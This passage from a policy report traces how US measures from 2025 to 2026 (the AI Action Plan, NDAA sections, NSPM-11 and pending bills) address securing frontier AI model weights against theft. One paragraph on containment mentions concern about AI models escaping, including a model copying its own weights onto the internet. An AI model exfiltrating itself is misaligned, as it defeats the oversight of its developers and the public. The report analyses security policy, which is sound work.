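The United States would also be badly placed for such an exchange if Gladstone is right about its weaknesses. Harris and Harris want offensive operations from "day one", but secure data centres would take more than a year to build. Until then, they say, an opponent could disable a $2 billion site for no more than $30,000. They hope to deter attacks by making them easier to trace, so that the United States could retaliate. China could try to deter American sabotage in the same way.

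The case for offence also depends on China's aims. Harris and Harris cite a Chinese investment of 1 trillion yuan in AI infrastructure as evidence that China may be making superintelligence a national priority. They value it at $275 billion after adjusting for lower Chinese prices, about twice the $137 billion that most reports gave. However, a country that mainly wanted to spread cheap, useful AI through its economy would also need a lot of infrastructure. Two specialists, Chan and Lohn, later told Congress that spreading AI in this way was closer to China's aim. If they are right, American sabotage could help start the race that Gladstone believes is already under way.

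Defensive measures do not carry the same risk, because a lab that fixes its access controls gives China no reason to attack it. The fix is also useful whether or not China is racing. The objection to the race framing is therefore much stronger against the offensive programme than against Gladstone's advice on security.

### From the Action Plan to an NSA guide

The US government has adopted measures that resemble several of Gladstone's defensive proposals, usually in voluntary form. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told agencies to "collaborate with leading American AI developers" on protection against hackers, insider threats and other dangers, and called for a centre where companies and government can share information about threats (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025, reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies). The plan sets no requirements for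 how labs protect their weights.

The Action Plan calls for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres that can withstand attacks by the most capable states. These standards are meant for military and intelligence use, not for the commercial sites where labs train their models. The plan also proposes opening federal land to data centres, mainly to speed up construction. It encourages companies to publish model weights and leaves the decision "fundamentally up to the developer", which is nearly the opposite of the position in Gladstone's 2024 plan.

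Arnold criticised the Action Plan's light approach and used Gladstone's findings to argue for binding rules. Under these rules, the riskiest models would need secure, government-audited data centres, and their developers would need federal clearance. He also supported the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which Darin LaHood had introduced in the House in June 2025. The bill would have the NSA write an "AI Security Playbook".

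According to congress.wiki (2025), a site that summarises bills, the Playbook would identify weaknesses at data centres and leading developers, and explain which stolen assets would do the most harm. It would also examine when the danger might be great enough to require heavy government involvement, and include a hypothetical plan for highly secure AI systems run by the government. The bill covers systems that could pose a grave national security threat if stolen, according to Congress Docket, another such site, such as AI that matches human experts in offensive hacking or in work on chemical and biological dangers.

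House leaders referred LaHood's bill to the Intelligence Committee, and Congress later enacted a similar but narrower task. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the annual law that sets defence policy, and the version for fiscal year 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. It amends the previous year's intelligence authorisation act, which gave the NSA's AI Security Center a basis in law. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025) gives the text, which requires the NSA to write guidance on defending AI from theft by hostile states. The guidance must:

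- identify weaknesses in advanced AI, especially those that could allow states to steal or sabotage it;
- identify the parts of the supply chain and development process that would help such states if they gained access to them;
- suggest ways to detect attacks, respond to them and recover.

Section 6601 is the closest Congress has come to Gladstone's proposal for NSA help, but it gives the duty to the NSA, not the labs. The NSA may work with companies "on a voluntary basis", and the section doesn't require their defences to be tested. It also omits the Playbook bill's hypothetical plan for government-run systems.

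It is unclear whether the NSA has finished this guidance. The AI page of its public news site listed nothing between a December 2025 paper on AI in industrial control systems and a June 2026 statement from the allied "Five Eyes" cyber agencies. The law allows the NSA to publish the guidance in classified form, so it may have done work that does not appear on the website. The September 2026 advisory on Chinese distillation dealt with a different problem.

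Section 1513 of the 2026 act comes closer to a binding rule. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the section requires the Pentagon to develop cyber and physical security standards for the AI it uses, which will become requirements in all relevant contracts. A lab that wants military business will have to meet some standard. The Pentagon must weigh the cost of these requirements against their benefits, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). However, the section is meant to protect the Pentagon from the risks of using AI, so it may not cover a lab's unreleased models.

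By mid-October 2026, the House had passed its version of the defence act for fiscal year 2027 and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Congress was still working on the act in early December.

### The 2026 memorandum and executive order

The closest match to Gladstone's 2025 recommendations is in a memorandum that President Trump signed in early June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells defence, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect advanced AI. These partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, joint exercises in attacking AI systems, help vetting staff, and better security at data centres. Officials had 120 days, until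 early October, to develop them.

The memorandum does not require labs to accept this help. The best-protected labs may be the most willing to join, since those with embarrassing weaknesses may prefer to keep the government out. It is unclear which companies have joined or what testing has taken place.

The White House memorandum directs agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. The memorandum's policies include keeping the AI systems that national security agencies use confidential and reliable. A lab with large government contracts would therefore have a financial reason to comply, but the memorandum sets no specific standard for protecting model weights.

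The public text also orders more intelligence work on foreign AI, which Harris and Harris had called a top priority. It does not mention the proposed offensive operations against Chinese AI projects. A classified annex was due within 90 days, so outsiders cannot tell whether the government has rejected that proposal or adopted it in secret.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* reports that, under an executive order from the same week, the NSA decides which systems count as "covered frontier models" and developers may then submit them for independent review. The review is meant to find and repair flaws before public release, which is a different task from preventing someone from copying the model.

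By October, some observers thought the arrangement looked less voluntary. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, describes a "de facto" system for licensing models, based on a framework the administration had not published. It is therefore unclear which models the framework covers or whether a lab must show that its weights are secure. Given such a system, Gladstone's 2024 licensing proposal may have been less unrealistic than it seemed, although Allen was right that the government would not soon outlaw large training runs.

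### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI: Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. This makes them the closest successors to the licensing agency that Gladstone proposed in 2024, but none had become law.

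The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some harm their models cause. A regulator that can refuse approval could in principle require developers to secure their model weights, but it is unclear whether any of the three proposals would require this.

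Recent concern has been at least as much about AI escaping as about spies getting in. In *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, Kelley (2026) reported in August that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted new rules on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Some of the same controls would help against theft. For example, a system that stops a model from copying its own weights onto the internet could also stop an employee from sending them out.

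A bipartisan Senate bill would take a narrower approach, creating reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI companies that work for the Pentagon (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Officials would learn more about some labs, but the bill would not necessarily make those labs change their security.

### How much came from Gladstone

Threat briefings, voluntary security guidance and a centre for sharing information were already common ideas in Washington, so similar proposals do not prove that Gladstone influenced the government. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article published in The Cipher Brief before the Action Plan, also recommended all three without citing Gladstone. It notes that a bipartisan Senate working group had already endorsed the centre.

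Gladstone had opportunities to influence policy. Harris and Harris spoke to dozens of congressional offices for the 2025 report, and they say the unredacted version reached the White House. Arnold's article shows that their findings were used to argue publicly for the Playbook bill. But there is no public record of an official attributing a particular measure to Gladstone.

The measures' own texts do little to settle the matter, since laws and presidential orders rarely name the reports behind them.

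| Measure | Does it require labs to protect their weights? | Does it name Gladstone's reports? |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI Security Readiness Act (bill, June 2025) | No; the NSA would write a playbook | Unclear |
| AI Action Plan (July 2025) | No; agencies "collaborate" with labs | Not in its passages on lab security |
| 2026 defence act, Section 6601 | No; the NSA must write guidance | No |
| 2026 defence act, Section 1513 | Only where a Pentagon contract requires it | Unclear |
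| Executive order (June 2026) | Apparently not; the review is voluntary | Unclear |
| NSPM-11 (June 2026) | No; it offers help to willing companies | No |
| Senate bill on AI contractors (October 2026) | Apparently not; its guidance is voluntary | Unclear |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals | Unclear | Unclear |

### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The company wanted to improve its security and its work on alignment, which aims to make AI behave as its developers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

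The announcement came nineteen months after Gladstone's second report, and there is no evidence that the report influenced it. The announcement shows that a leading lab will sometimes give up speed voluntarily, which Gladstone's sources doubted. Six weeks is much shorter than the 18 to 24 months one of those sources thought SL4 would take, but it may be long enough to finish improvements already under way.
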